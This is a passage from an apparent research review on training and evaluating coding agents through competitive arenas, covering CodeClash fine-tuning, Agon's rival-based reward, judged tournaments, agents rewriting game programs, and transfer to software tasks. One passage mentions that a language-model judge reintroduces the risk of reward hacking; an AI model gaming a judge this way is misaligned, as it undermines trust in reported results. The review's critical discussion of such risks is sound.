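CodeClash tournaments record in detail what each agent did. Zhang (2026), in *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent*, used records from BattleSnake to fine-tune Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight relative of the model that came last in CodeClash. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-Coder-30B often submitted snake programs that did not run and seldom looked at the results of earlier rounds.

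The model learned by imitation, first from its own games and then from those of other agents. Zhang also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the reasoning in its own records, leaving the commands unchanged. Before each command, the new text gave what the agent had just observed, the purpose of the next step and the action it would take.

| Records used for training | Opponent | Rounds won–lost–tied |
|---|---|---|
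| The model's own games | Untrained model | 8–2–0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Plus | Untrained model | 1–4–0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Untrained model | 2–1–0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewritten, about 150 records | Untrained model | 6–2–1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewritten, up to 430 records | Untrained model | 9–3–1 |
| Same as above | Qwen3 Coder Plus | 12–0–0 |
| Same as above | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0–15–0 |

These samples are small. Even if the rounds were independent, a model no better than its opponent would win at least nine of 12 decided rounds about 7% of the time. The rounds are not independent, because each program carries over into the next round. The results were also sensitive to a minor setting, the number of turns in each training stretch. The version in the fourth row trained on stretches of four turns, whereas versions that trained on stretches of two or eight turns each won one round and lost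 12.

The counts leave out every round in which one side won all 1,000 games or all 1,000 were ties. Zhang treats these rounds as abnormal because they usually happen when an agent has broken its snake, for instance by deleting the code that starts it. Breaking its own program therefore doesn't hurt a model's results in the table, even though avoiding such mistakes is a large part of being a good coding agent.

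Training did change how the model used its commands. It spent 21.5% of them checking the results of rounds, up from 1.2% before training, compared with 31.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it never examined the records of individual games, which could have shown it how it lost. Claude spent 18.3% of its commands on those records.

Wins and losses played almost no part in the training beyond influencing which agents to imitate. No action became more likely because it had led to a win. Another version gave extra weight to records in which the agent checked its code after editing, and it lost to the untrained model three rounds to six. The experiment is better evidence about imitation than about arenas as a training signal, and it did not test the model on ordinary software tasks.

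### Agon: rewarding a model for beating its rival

Beliaev (2026), in *Agon*, used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends partly on a rival. Two models attempt the same problems and take turns in two roles. They share one frozen base model, and each has its own small set of trainable weights. A training step works as follows:

1. The drafter writes eight solutions to a problem and learns from them by ordinary GRPO.
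2. The challenger receives a summary of each draft, without the final answer, and writes one solution for each.
3. A fixed checker decides which solutions are correct. For code, this means running unit tests.
4. The challenger learns from its own group of eight solutions, and the models swap roles for the next step.

Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the challenger's reward is

reward = 2c + c(1 − d)

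where c is 1 if the challenger is right and d is 1 if the draft was right. A correct solution earns 2 when the draft was also correct and 3 when the draft was wrong. A wrong solution earns 0.

The bonus has an effect only if attempts in the same group face drafts of different quality. Suppose four challengers face the same wrong draft and two succeed. Their rewards are 3, 3, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the draft had been right, the rewards would be 2, 2, 0 and 0, but the advantages would be the same because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Now suppose one successful challenger faced a wrong draft and the other a right one. The rewards become 3, 2, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.35, +0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. The model now learns more from the success against the wrong draft than from the success against the right one.

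Subtracting the rival's score does not help either. The challenger's attempt cannot change a draft that already exists, so on average the subtraction adds nothing useful to the update. In Beliaev's experiments, training on the difference between the two scores reached 49% on the mathematics problems, close to the 46% reached without competition.

| Method | Mathematics, 0.6 billion parameters | Code, 1.7 billion parameters |
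|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | 18% |
| GRPO | 30% | 24% |
| GRPO, then revising its own answer | 35% | – |
| Trained to read a rival's draft, no bonus | 46% | 29% |
| Agon | 61% | 34% |

The code problems are the easy ones from CodeContests. In the last two rows, one model writes a draft and the other reads it before answering, so these methods get two passes at each problem, while plain GRPO gets one. In mathematics, the drafter alone solved 46% in a single pass, so the second pass does not explain the whole gain.

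Each figure comes from a single training run, and nobody has measured how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. With 300 test problems, chance in the evaluation alone gives a margin of about 5.5 points either way. Beliaev also tried both orders of the two models and reported whichever did better on the test problems. The 15 points that competition added in mathematics are probably more than noise, but the five points it added in code could easily be chance.

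It is also unclear whether competition explains the gain. The bonus gives more weight to correct answers written after a bad draft, which are presumably harder to produce, and Beliaev acknowledges that this weighting alone might account for the gain. The advantage over GRPO in mathematics shrank from 31 points with the smallest model to 12 with a 4-billion-parameter model.

Agon still depends on fixed tests. Once both models solve every problem, every challenger earns 2 and the groups are silent again.

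### Judged contests between attempts

*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) holds contests only when the usual right-or-wrong reward gives no information. It keeps that reward for groups containing both right and wrong attempts, and runs a tournament when a group's attempts are all right or all wrong. A separate language model compares the reasoning in two attempts and picks the better one. To save time, each new attempt is compared only with the best, worst and middle attempts so far. A statistical model similar to Elo turns the results into rewards between 0 and 1.

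About 43% of groups went to the tournament. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics and science scored 52.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 46.7% for the same model trained only on right-or-wrong rewards. The training data contained no programming problems, so this is some evidence that rewarding wins can help in a related field. The tournaments also roughly halved the number of attempts needed per training step, because the trainer no longer had to discard groups that gave no training signal.

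The contest format may not explain much of the coding result. The model reached 50.7% on LiveCodeBench when the judge graded each attempt separately, and 50.4% with a tournament for every group, following *ArenaRL* (2026). The main judge had 685 billion parameters, so the smaller model was partly learning from a much stronger one, as in SWE-growth. Using a language model as the judge also brings back the risk of reward hacking, whereas a code arena decides each match by running the programs.

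### Agents that improve a program between matches

Agents have made more obvious progress in arenas by rewriting a game-playing program without changing their own weights. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, tested this on 12 games from an annual programming contest at Tsinghua University, with 1,920 archived programs by human contestants as opponents. An agent could play 128 matches against opponents of its choice and study detailed replays. It could also test up to 16 versions of its program against all the opponents for that game, and its best result counted.

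Claude Opus 5.5 with the Claude Code scaffold ranked first in six of the 12 games. None of the seven model and scaffold combinations came first in the other six, which mostly had longer and more complicated rules. More practice did not solve this. Yang, Liu and colleagues gave another model, GLM-5.3, three times as many matches in four games where it had done poorly. Its best result improved in two and stayed the same in the other two.

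They also compared full replays with bare reports of whether the program had won each practice match. With replays, GLM-5.3 ranked 1st instead of 11th in one game, 9th instead of 22nd in another and 15th instead of 23rd in a third. Unlike a bare result, a replay shows where a plan went wrong. The improvement in each of these games is fairly convincing evidence that replays help, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the first game, what appears to be the same setting produced a rating of 2097 in one experiment and 2704 in another, a larger gap than the one between replays and bare results.

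Agents that practised only against the top four programs got the lowest ratings in all three games. This fits the variance formula, because a mediocre program loses nearly every such match and its losses look alike. Agents did better when they chose their own opponents or worked their way up from the 30th-ranked program.

These rankings may partly reflect overfitting, because the agents were ranked against the same opponents that gave them feedback during development, and an agent could keep the best of 16 evaluations. Yang, Liu and colleagues state that their results do not measure performance against unseen opponents. First place goes to the agent with the highest rating against the whole pool, so an agent can rank first without beating the best human program head to head.

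In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) kept practice and evaluation separate. They gave agents a description of a game, a way to interact with it and an empty file, and the agents had to write a program that could play without further help from a model. The researchers then ran the program on maps or starting positions the agent had not seen. The opponents in StarCraft II and Civilization were the games' built-in computer players, which did not evolve.

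OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs to play StarCraft II at the highest difficulty, where the computer player cheats. They won 16, 5 and 12 of their 16 games each, while every program by Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5 lost all its games. In Civilization, Astra's three programs won all 48 games at the standard one-on-one setting.

The programs did worse against opponents they were not written for. Astra's programs for StarCraft II's Elite difficulty won 12 to 16 of 16 games at that difficulty, but at most one of six against the strongest computer player. Its Civilization programs won 74% of decided games under seven other conditions, and most of the decline came from adding a second opponent. Practice against a harder opponent carried over better to easier ones. The best program written for the top StarCraft II difficulty won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels.

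Huang and Xiao found a related weakness in how agents test their work. In a dungeon game whose layout depends on a number called a seed, agents ended 65 of 91 sessions without testing their final program on any new seed. Late in these sessions, almost every seed that a new version gained was one that an earlier version had beaten and a later one had lost. This looks much like the cycling in evolving populations, even though nothing in the game was adapting.

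Changing the practice games partway through a session sometimes helped. Huang and Xiao paused sessions and continued each one twice, once with the old practice seeds and once with new ones. For Fable 5, the new seeds raised the final success rate by 12.4 points on average. Nine of the 12 pairs finished, and all nine showed a gain. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 showed no clear gain. Many of the Opus sessions were already near a perfect score when paused, and some of the Sonnet sessions never used the practice games. So renewing the tests can help when the agent uses them and still has room to improve, and doing so doesn't require an intelligent opponent.

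### Code or weights?

Changing a program between attempts can also work better than training a model to play directly. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, using 170 tasks in video games that keep running while the player thinks. A 27-billion-parameter model that wrote and revised a program made 47.8% progress on average, while a 2-billion-parameter model they trained to choose moves itself made 30.9%.

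The comparison favours the program because it came from a larger model and was scored on the best of up to eight tries. Model size does not seem to explain the whole difference, though, because the small trained model did as well as the large one on 31 of the tasks when both chose their moves directly. Further training of the small model on a single game brought only modest gains.

The reward in this study was the game score rather than a win. The first attempts at reinforcement learning still gave no clear improvement when a whole game counted as one result. Qiu and colleagues then credited each of the model's replies with the points scored from that reply onward. Assigning credit to individual actions is harder for a coding agent in an arena, because it issues all its commands before its program starts to play.

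### Does arena training help with ordinary software work?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a coding model by reinforcement learning on arena results and then tested it on ordinary software tasks. It is therefore still unknown whether skills learned in code arenas transfer to such tasks.

The closest result is a baseline in *Socratic-SWE*, adapted from SPIRAL, a method that trains a model through zero-sum games against itself. In the adapted version, one side plants bugs and the other repairs them. On SWE-bench Verified, the model went from 42.6% to 44.4% after two rounds of training, then fell to 44.0% after the third. On SWE-Bench Pro, it went from 17.2% to 18.2% and then 17.8%. The final gains are seven tasks out of 500 and four out of 731, which could be chance. Self-play SWE-RL, which is not strictly zero-sum, gained 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified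 with the same number of training tasks.

This is only weak evidence against training on wins. *Socratic-SWE* attributes the decline to a lack of checks that run the code, and such checks could be added to a zero-sum game. A contest over one bug also differs from a tournament between two programs, where an agent has to decide for itself what to improve.

Training on SWE-Duel would be closer to ordinary work, since its contests take place in real software projects, but so far researchers have only used it to rank agents. Minn and colleagues could add a new participant to the ranking after just five matches without changing the order of the others. Training would require telling apart versions of one model that differ only slightly. By the Elo formula, detecting a 50-point improvement takes hundreds of matches per version, even against an equal opponent, and each software match is a long task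 for two agents.
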